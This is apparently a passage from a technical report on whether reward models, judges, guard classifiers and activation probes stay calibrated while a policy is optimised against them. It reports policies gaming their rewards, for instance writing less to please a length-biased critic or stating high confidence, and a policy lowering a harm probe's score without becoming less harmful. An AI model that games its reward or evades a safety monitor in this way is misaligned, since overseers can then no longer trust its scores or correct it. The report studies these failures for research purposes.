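Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as common. If the reference policy gives some response once in a billion tries, best-of-100 will output it at most once in 10 million. The exact KL-regularised optimum can increase a response's probability by a much larger factor when β is small. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that, even without a KL penalty, the optimum only produces responses that the reference model can produce. That is a weak restriction for a language model, which gives almost any string of words some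 tiny probability.

Training a policy can also change the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores, because each parameter update by an algorithm such as PPO affects many responses at once. Suppose bulleted lists earn high scores on some prompts. The policy may start writing lists on all prompts, so that lists go from a tenth to nine tenths of its responses with a score of 0.80. If lists are worse than other responses with that score, the average quality of responses scoring 0.80 falls even on a single prompt, which could not happen under the exact optimum.

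*How to post-train on a surrogate* shows that, in this report's notation, a policy's shortfall on the training objective equals β times its KL divergence from that optimum. With β = 0.05, a policy that falls short by only 0.1 points is 2 nats away, which can be enough for its responses to look quite different. So a policy can do very well on the training objective and still lack the optimum's convenient property.

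In an example from image generation, He and colleagues trained a model with a reward for how accurately software could read the text in its pictures. The standard method produced legible text, but the images were noisy and unrealistic, with blurry backgrounds. They attribute this kind of failure to images outside the region where the reward can be trusted. The reward was a text-reading score, not a model of human preference, so the example is only suggestive about calibration.

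### The optimiser's curse

Before RLHF, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described a version of this problem: people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

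This is consistent with the result that selecting on a calibrated score is harmless, because an unbiased estimate need not be calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if options worth v have an average estimate of v. It is calibrated if options with an estimate of v are worth v on average. In the example, every option is worth 0 and the estimates average 0, so they are unbiased. But an option with an estimate of 0.85 is also worth 0, so they are badly calibrated.

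Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends starting with a prior distribution for the true values, updating it on the estimates, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the assumed errors are right, the posterior mean is calibrated, so the chosen option's true value matches it on average. For reward models, the prior is hard to get right for extreme scores because there is hardly any data there.

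*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the top candidate's score is expected to overstate its true value when errors are normally distributed. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and half of their variance is noise, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected score of 1.54 and an expected true value of 0.77. For the best of 100, these rise to 2.51 and 1.25. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but so does the true value.

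Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why true quality falls in the worked example. Gao and colleagues make the same argument about reward models. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. It can fall only if the relation between proxy and true reward changes at high scores. They suggest that this happens when a reward model keeps rewarding a feature such as length past the point where it helps.

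### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring this in detail with human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

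The gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R for the gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is the early benefit of optimisation and b measures how quickly the proxy stops being useful. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a / 2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats, which takes an n of about 1,400, and would return to its starting value at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

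Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a limit in nats suited to one method does not carry over to the other.

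One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single prompts are erratic, and the best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.)

Gao and colleagues had also recalibrated the proxies by rescaling their scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set. A large gap still developed between proxy and gold scores. The rescaling kept the responses in the same order, so it could not have changed which one best-of-n sampling selected.

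The gold reward model is only a stand-in for people. It had the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their errors, in which case the experiment understates the problem. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Its main addition is the effect of dataset size. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, so the budget should grow only with log M. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter.

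This pattern fitted the peak gains closely for both best-of-n sampling and the exact KL-regularised optimum, though for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. The experiment did not train a policy. It approximated the optimum by reweighting responses from the reference policy, so it tests what happens when errors at high scores become common, but not when training produces new kinds of response. The same work cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

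### Is there a single best amount of optimisation?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove that true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses. The percentile of the response selected by best-of-n sampling then has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which shifts steadily towards the top percentiles as n grows. The theorem requires a shift of this kind and a bounded true reward. It allows four patterns: true reward only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

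As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose responses are good only if their proxy score is between the 60th and 80th percentiles or above the 99.5th. The share of good winners is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.31 at n = 3, 0.11 at n = 20 and 0.92 at n = 500, which makes two turning points. A further condition fixes this. Write r(u) for the average true reward at percentile u. Integrating by parts gives

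expected true reward = r(1) − ∫ r′(u) uⁿ du

As n grows, the factor uⁿ moves the weight towards the top percentiles. If the slope r′ changes sign only once, average quality can have only one turning point. The worked example meets this condition, since quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.4 as the score increases, and its average quality peaks once, at n = 22. The smooth average curves that Gao and colleagues found suggest that many real reward models also meet it, at least when averaged over prompts.

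Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, aims to stop optimisation where true reward peaks. It takes responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which expected true reward stops changing. It can also tune soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. In one test, they made the proxy equal to the true reward except in the top 5% of responses, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n sampling earned around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested small reward models trained on labels from a gold model. In that setting, they report that an ordinary search over settings can find a good operating point, even if a developer has only preference data and no true scores.

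HedgeTune does not improve the calibration of the scores. Soft best-of-n sampling still selects by score alone, so in the worked example 40% of the responses scoring 0.99 would still be good. HedgeTune limits how often such responses are selected, whereas pessimistic versions of best-of-n lower the scores of responses whose scores are uncertain. HedgeTune also needs true scores for the rare responses at the top, either from people or from a stronger and more expensive model. With 100 labelled responses from the worked example, there is a 37% chance that none scores 0.99. Quality would then seem to rise with the score across the whole range, and HedgeTune would not limit the optimisation.

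## What happens to calibration while a policy trains against a reward?

To check whether a scorer stays calibrated, researchers have to label the policy's own responses as it trains. Human labels are expensive, so the fullest measurement comes from mathematics, where a program can compare each final answer with a known one.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor of FuturixAI trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 problems from the public MATH dataset. The reward came from a judge with about 27 billion parameters, which FuturixAI also built. Given a problem and a response, the judge outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without access to the answer key.

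Agnihotri and Kapoor first calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They used Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by a fitted slope and adds a fitted offset. The slope was close to 1 and the offset was −0.56, so the correction mostly lowered the probabilities, turning 0.50 into 0.36. They then froze the judge and trained the policy for 100 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. They used the answer key to check which answers were right, but not to compute the reward.

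For comparison, they trained a second policy with a simpler judge, the Qwen model underlying FuturixAI's judge. Its score was the next-token probability it gave to the option "correct". They calibrated this judge with the same procedure.

| On the policy's own answers | FuturixAI judge | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
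| Mean score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The last row gives the range over the 100 steps and is the best evidence on policy-induced shift. The FuturixAI judge's mean score stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout, whereas it would have risen relative to that accuracy if the policy had been finding answers that the judge overrated. A steady underestimate of about 0.05 would also account for most of the judge's ECE.

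The policy's answers to test problems grew from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056, which probably reflects better reasoning. Growing length is often a sign that a policy is exploiting its reward, but a policy trained on the answer key itself ended up at a similar length, 1,049 tokens.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single 100-step run with one small policy, and the company that built the judge also tested it. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, which may have made the policy's mistakes easy to spot. The correctness of a final answer is much better defined than human preference. The judge is not a Bradley–Terry model, and there is no sign that the policy reached the heavy optimisation at which Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

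### Overconfidence on hard problems

The judge did worse in another experiment, which used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Over 50 training steps, the judge gave answers a mean probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The ECE was 0.11, which equals the gap between those two figures. They can be equal only if the errors in different bins don't cancel, so practically all of the error was overconfidence. The judge's ranking of answers suffered less, with an AUROC of 0.89.

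Training against the judge probably did not cause the miscalibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose problems that the policy had got wrong, which lowers the share of right answers at any given score even before training begins. The judge also accepted a steady 9–10% of wrong answers as correct throughout the run. They attribute the miscalibration to having fitted the Platt correction to problems of mixed difficulty, and suggest refitting it on about 100 labelled hard answers.

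These hard problems made up 31% of the full training set. The good average calibration on that set may therefore have come from overconfidence on hard problems and underconfidence on easier ones offsetting each other.

### What is known about Bradley–Terry models

No one appears to have published a reliability diagram for a Bradley–Terry reward model on responses from a policy training against it. Two older experiments with human labels come closest. They compare average predictions with average preferences, which can reveal overestimation but not how the error varies with the score.

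Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a range of KL coefficients. They asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries, and checked the results against the reward model's predictions. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. Overconfidence alone can't explain the anti-correlation, because the reward model's ranking had also failed.

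Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with an unusually well-calibrated reward model. They trained it for one pass through the data, which limits how far hard labels can widen the score gaps. On held-out pairs, a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, while one also trained on harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident.

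Crowdworkers then compared versions of the policy saved during RLHF, and their choices were used to calculate Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The reward model's predicted ratings were significantly higher than those calculated from the crowdworkers' choices.

Part of this discrepancy came from differences in the conversations. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworker tests, the models under comparison had also written the earlier turns. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. They suggest that the rest may have arisen because the reward model was miscalibrated on the policy's responses, or because preferences do not add up in the way that Bradley–Terry scores must.

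In a test that needed fewer resources, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models agreed early in training, but later the model used only for scoring gave lower scores. The gap probably understates the problem, because the two models may share some mistakes.

A policy's outputs can also resemble a reward model's labelled data on some prompts and not on others. In one run, the policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range of the labelled data, while its harmlessness scores moved to the upper extreme of that range. Some policies from this period recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. That response may well win a comparison against a harmful one, but the labelled data contained few examples of anything better.

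Good responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model chose correctly in 74% of pairs from the original language model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from RLHF policies. For a reward model to stay calibrated as a policy improves, the average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair therefore has to shrink.

More comparisons from the original policy will not generally solve this, because the scores that best fit its responses may not fit the new policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues show that those scores can then also push the new policy in the wrong direction, even with unlimited comparisons from the original policy.

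*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports calibration results for a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, though on a fixed set of answers. Putting each raw score through the sigmoid gave an average of 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were right. A single reward score does not imply a probability, so this gap should not be read as overconfidence. After Platt scaling on 100 labels, the model's ECE fell from 0.455 to 0.073. Its Brier score was still worse than that of FuturixAI's judge (0.217 against 0.184), although it did better than the judge on two benchmarks built from preference comparisons.

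### How an error in the score reaches the policy

Miscalibration matters for training only if it changes the policy's updates. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, work out when it does, for a reward model that predicts whether a software agent has fixed a bug. Let r be the score of a response y, and let c be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward. Leaving out refinements, the average update for a prompt is

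E[r ∇log π(y)]

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The ideal update would use c in place of r, so the error in the update is

E[(r − c) ∇log π(y)]

Shum and colleagues conclude that a calibrated score makes this error zero. That isn't quite right. A score that always equals the policy's success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet it produces no update at all, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. It helps to split the error in the score into two parts:

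r − c = (r − E[c | r]) + (E[c | r] − c)

The first bracket is the calibration error. The second is the difference between a response's correctness and the average correctness of responses with the same score. Calibration removes the first but leaves the second, which matters whenever the policy could move towards the better responses at a given score.

Suppose a policy writes a long response half the time and a short one half the time, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of a long response. 60% of the long responses are correct, as are 80% of the short ones. The gradient for the parameter is 0.25 times the difference between the average rewards for long and short responses:

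| Scorer | Score if long | Score if short | ECE | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Same score for both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 too low for both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 too high for long responses | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 | +0.025 |

The scorer with the worst ECE gives exactly the right gradient because its error is the same for every response. The scorer that overrates long responses has half that ECE but makes the policy worse. An error harms the policy when it varies with something the policy can change, such as length.

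Shum and colleagues also argue that miscalibration always makes updates noisier. Halving every score is a counterexample, since it miscalibrates an accurate scorer but makes the updates smaller and less noisy.

### Comparing answers within a group

The training method in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a judge scores every answer to a problem 0.2 too low, the subtraction removes the error.

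Errors that make the gap between right and wrong answers too small do not cancel, but they may only slow training. In the run on hard problems, right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, which included partial credit for sound early steps. The answer key would have given 1 and 0, so the gap of 0.32 still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less strongly. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would also cancel a uniform shrinking of the gaps, but Agnihotri and Kapoor left that step out.

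This leaves the order of the answers within each group, where the two judges differed less than their ECEs suggest. When only one of eight answers was right, the FuturixAI judge gave it the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for next-token probabilities. In 57% of all groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so there was no correct order.

The resulting policies had these accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems:

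| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Next-token probabilities | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with either judge clearly improved the policy, and the policy trained with the FuturixAI judge did as well as the one trained on the answer key. But its 1.3-point lead over the policy trained with next-token probabilities could easily be chance (p = 0.16, 95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), and testing one saved policy twice gave results almost a point apart. Halving the judge's calibration error therefore produced no clear improvement in the policy, though the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one.

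### When a poor reward model ruins training

Shum and colleagues' results suggest a much larger effect. They compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts at a software task, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the models as rewards in training, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The successful model's ECE was about a third of the other's, and its AUROC was 0.095 higher.

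A reward model that ranks a correct attempt highest is good enough for best-of-n selection. But it can still give high scores to many wrong attempts, and policy-gradient training makes those more likely too.

In a larger experiment, they trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. The best reward combined unit tests with their final reward model, SWE-RM. The policy trained on it scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, compared with 51.8% when trained on unit tests alone. The combined reward is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the attempt passes the tests. A passing attempt therefore never gets a lower reward than a failing one, which limits the harm a bad score can do.

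Rewards from a poorly calibrated model hurt the policy's performance far more. On four other benchmarks, the policy trained on those rewards solved between 10% and 21% of the tasks, while a policy trained on SWE-RM's scores alone solved between 19% and 33%. Calibration may not explain the whole gap, because the poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUROC and was trained on only 5,000 examples from one dataset, whereas SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 from several. The two models in the smaller comparison were trained on equal amounts of data, but the data came from different mixtures of sources and had different shares of successful attempts.

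These experiments show that a reward model's success in best-of-n selection poorly predicts its performance in training. They don't show how much of the difference was due to calibration. A cleaner test would distort one reward model's scores with an increasing function, which would change the calibration but not the ranking.

Shum and colleagues measured calibration on attempts by fixed policies, not by the policy in training, but calibration still varied with the policy. The SWE-Gym verifier, an older reward model for software tasks, had an ECE of 0.164 on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B and 0.283 on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

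### Errors that a policy learns to exploit

A scorer can rank answers well overall and still contain a harmful error. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a critic, a model that estimates the chance that a partly written solution will turn out right. PPO normally trains a critic alongside the policy to reduce noise in the policy's updates. The researchers instead froze their critic and used its score for each answer as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy learning mathematics.

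The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on answers from an early version of the policy and 0.96 on answers from a later one. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.43). The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing less, without getting more answers right, and it stopped reasoning when Li and colleagues trained it on the raw score.

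Their solution used 512 labelled answers from the policy at the start of training. They estimated the effect of length on the score separately for right and wrong answers and subtracted it. They then replaced the score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so answers above the threshold gained nothing from a higher score. Both changes were necessary. With the length correction but no threshold, the policy did better for a time than one trained on the answer key, then lost the gain. With both, the policy matched the one trained on the answer key in runs of more than 300 steps, with no KL penalty.

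The best threshold depended on the critic, ranging from 0.46 to 1.08 across nine versions saved during the critic's own training. A probability can't exceed 1, so the critic's outputs weren't meaningful as probabilities, even though it was good at ranking.

Reward models trained on preferences can similarly overrate confident language. Bai and colleagues gave an early example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a detailed explanation with subtle errors. Their reward models scored the second response much higher, although the researchers considered it worse.

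Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They took responses from RewardBench and made two copies of each, identical except that one ended with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when RewardBench marks the response as the worse of its pair. Comparing answers within a group can't cancel this error, because the policy can state a different confidence for each answer.

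Leng and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with PPO, and in one run a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the policy to state its confidence. After that run, the policy's stated confidence matched its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, less well than after ordinary PPO. The ECE was 0.222, compared with 0.173, and the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.58, so the policy's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

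Two remedies reduced the ECE on CommonsenseQA. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, which reduced the ECE to 0.121. The other removes the confidence statement before scoring the response, then rewards high confidence if the score is above a running average and low confidence if it is below. This reduced the ECE to 0.046 with almost no change in accuracy. However, the AUROC was 0.58, the same as after ordinary PPO, so the policy had probably learned to state a more suitable level of confidence overall without getting better at recognising its own mistakes.

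## Do harm classifiers stay calibrated when the model they judge changes?

Most harm classifiers take text as input, so a change in the policy affects their scores only through the responses it writes. Others, called probes, take the policy's internal activations as input, so an update to the policy can change their scores even when the text is the same. Developers also train policies to lower their harm scores, which means the policy is optimised against the classifier as it would be against a reward model.

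### Guard models that read text

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% on users' prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% on models' responses, by MD-Judge. The highest averages were around 28% on both. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. All the guards except MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guard models tended to be overconfident.

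Liu and colleagues also checked whether calibration depends on which model wrote the response. They used responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and measured ECE separately for ten response models. Here are the results for four guards and five of the response models:

| Guard | Llama 2 | Qwen | Solar | Koala | Starling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
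| Llama-Guard | 10.5% | 23.0% | 49.4% | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 40.8% | 27.1% | 22.2% | 31.3% | 27.8% |
| WildGuard | 17.0% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 37.3% | 18.6% |
| MD-Judge | 24.1% | 14.4% | 19.3% | 26.2% | 26.0% |

Each response model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so a guard's accuracy on any one model's responses has a standard error of up to 9 points. Most of the differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between 10.5% and 49.4% is too large for that.

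Of the ten response models, Llama-Guard had its lowest ECE on Llama 2 and its highest on Solar, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive had the reverse. This is probably because Llama-Guard is biased towards "safe" and Aegis-Guard-Defensive towards "unsafe". Given a blank prompt and response, Llama-Guard assigns "safe" a probability of 73%, compared with 29% for Aegis-Guard-Defensive. If Llama 2 refused most of the attacks, a guard biased towards "safe" would usually be right about its responses, and one biased towards "unsafe" would often be wrong. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that some guards learned from the responses of a single model family. Llama-Guard's training responses came from Llama models, which could also explain its low ECE on Llama 2.

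Newer guards don't seem to be much better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guards on seven benchmarks in *Safety Reconstructed*. Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for its predecessor, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 also had a log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label) of 1.69. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.69, so some of its mistakes must have been extremely confident. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* that general-purpose language models have the same problem when they act as moderators.

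These averages depend heavily on the benchmark. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3.2% on one set of responses and 23.5% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports an ECE above 48% for ShieldGemma models, whose ECE averaged between 12% and 20% in Lek and colleagues' tests. A published ECE is therefore a poor predictor of how well calibrated a guard will be on a new policy's responses.

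Harm classifiers can flag a safe response because the prompt is unsafe, and this error matters especially when a policy becomes safer. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe prompt. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for classifying prompts and responses. If safety training teaches a policy to refuse unsafe prompts, its responses become safe while the prompts stay the same, so a classifier that is strongly influenced by the prompt will overestimate how many responses are unsafe.

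All of this evidence compares different language models, or different benchmarks, at a single point in time. It shows that a guard's calibration can vary with which model wrote the text, but not how calibration changes during one policy's training, where successive versions are much more alike than Llama 2 and Solar.

### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations on a text as input. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes these activations anyway. But a developer fits a probe to one version of the model, and a later version may represent the same text differently.

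In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models. Each embedding was the vector of activations at the last token, scaled to a length of 1. The researchers then simulated a model update by adding random noise to the embeddings. With noise they describe as about 2% of the embedding's length, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the same as guessing. Mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored only average confidence could easily miss this failure.

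The size of the rise in ECE is unclear because the paper's text gives an increase from 1.2% to 22.6%, while its calibration figure gives 6.1% to 26.9%.

The noise was also far larger than 2%. The paper's formula adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which is 60% of the embedding's length. That turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the 1 degree stated in the paper. Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they moved every embedding by the same vector. This is puzzling because such a shift should change all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, keeping them in the same order and leaving the AUROC almost unchanged. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that real updates may behave differently from the simulated ones.

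Shire and Kim (2026) tested real updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* and found a different kind of failure. They used 16 pairs of public models, each with an older model and a successor, and tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons. For each pair, they trained a probe on the older model to recognise harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model, using the same prompts.

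The probes ranked prompts almost as well as before, with AUROC never changing by more than 0.006. But the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. It rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version. An update to the instruction-tuned version had the opposite effect, cutting the share of harmful prompts detected from 74% to 37%.

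Both failures can occur with a stable AUROC because an update can shift the scores of harmful and benign prompts together. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more benign prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim reproduced most of the changes in the false-alarm rate by adjusting only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of the 63 cases for which they had preregistered this prediction, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. So on benign prompts a real update acts roughly like an offset and a slope on the logit, as in Platt scaling, whereas Sahoo and colleagues' random noise destroyed the ranking.

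Shire and Kim measured error rates at a threshold, not expected calibration error. But the prompts and their labels stayed the same, so a probe whose probabilities rise for all the prompts can't have been calibrated both before and after the update.

RLHF may disturb probes less than other kinds of training do. Four of the updates were late stages of training, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These four updates multiplied the false-alarm rate by between 0.78 and 1.06. Preliminary work for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the available models trained by reinforcement learning had barely changed from their base models. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, so these models could not show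 whether a probe survives change.

The content of the training data also affects calibration. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on general instructions and on two safety datasets. General instructions moved the probe's false-alarm rate away from its target by a typical factor of about 1.5. The safety datasets moved it by a factor of between 5 and 14, although one of them contained some of the test prompts. Safety training also moved the activations further and more in the direction that the probe reads. Training a model to be safer may therefore be more likely to miscalibrate its harm probes than training it to follow instructions.

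The false-alarm rate is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran their stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. This returned the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target and needed no new labels. Resetting the threshold does not recalibrate the probabilities, which would also require harmful examples. The method also depends on keeping harmful prompts out of the stored set. When ten harmful prompts with high scores were among the 1,000 used to set the threshold, the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

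Checking AUROC would have missed nearly all of these failures. For instance, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that the AUROC of its safety probes changed by only about one point after fine-tuning on refusals. This suggests the probes ranked examples about as well as before, but their old thresholds may have stopped working.

### When the policy learns to lower the score

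In the cases so far, the policy changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A policy trained against the classifier can learn to lower its score without becoming less harmful. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a policy was trained against a fixed harm probe. The average score fell for harmful and harmless responses alike, until the average harmful response was below the threshold. A newly fitted probe could still have told the two groups apart.

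For classifiers that read text, the best-known method is Safe RLHF. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers which of two responses was more harmful, and also whether each response was safe. They trained a cost model C on both kinds of label. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse C_worse) − log σ(s_better C_better)

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two treat each response as if the crowdworker had compared it with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is 0. Unlike a reward score, the cost therefore has a meaningful zero point, and σ(C) can serve as the probability that a single response is harmful.

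The policy then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost grows when the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below.

Dai and colleagues limited the average cost because they could not enforce the limit on every possible response. But the average can fall without any drop in the number of harmful responses. Suppose the limit is 0, and out of 100 responses 80 are safe with a cost of −1 and 20 are harmful with a cost of 5. The average is 0.2, which is above the limit. If further training lowers the cost of each safe response to −2, the average falls to −0.6 and the policy meets the limit, with all 20 harmful responses unchanged. Perfect calibration would not prevent this, because the safe responses may really have become safer.

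Over three rounds of training with the method, the share of the policy's responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. However, Dai and colleagues collected new responses from the current policy in every round and trained a new cost model on the labels, so the result provides little evidence about whether a single cost model stays reliable as the policy changes.

The cost models classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Each figure is for a new model on new data, so the lower figures do not show that a single model got worse. From the second round, the data also included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses, and the responses to these may have been harder to classify.

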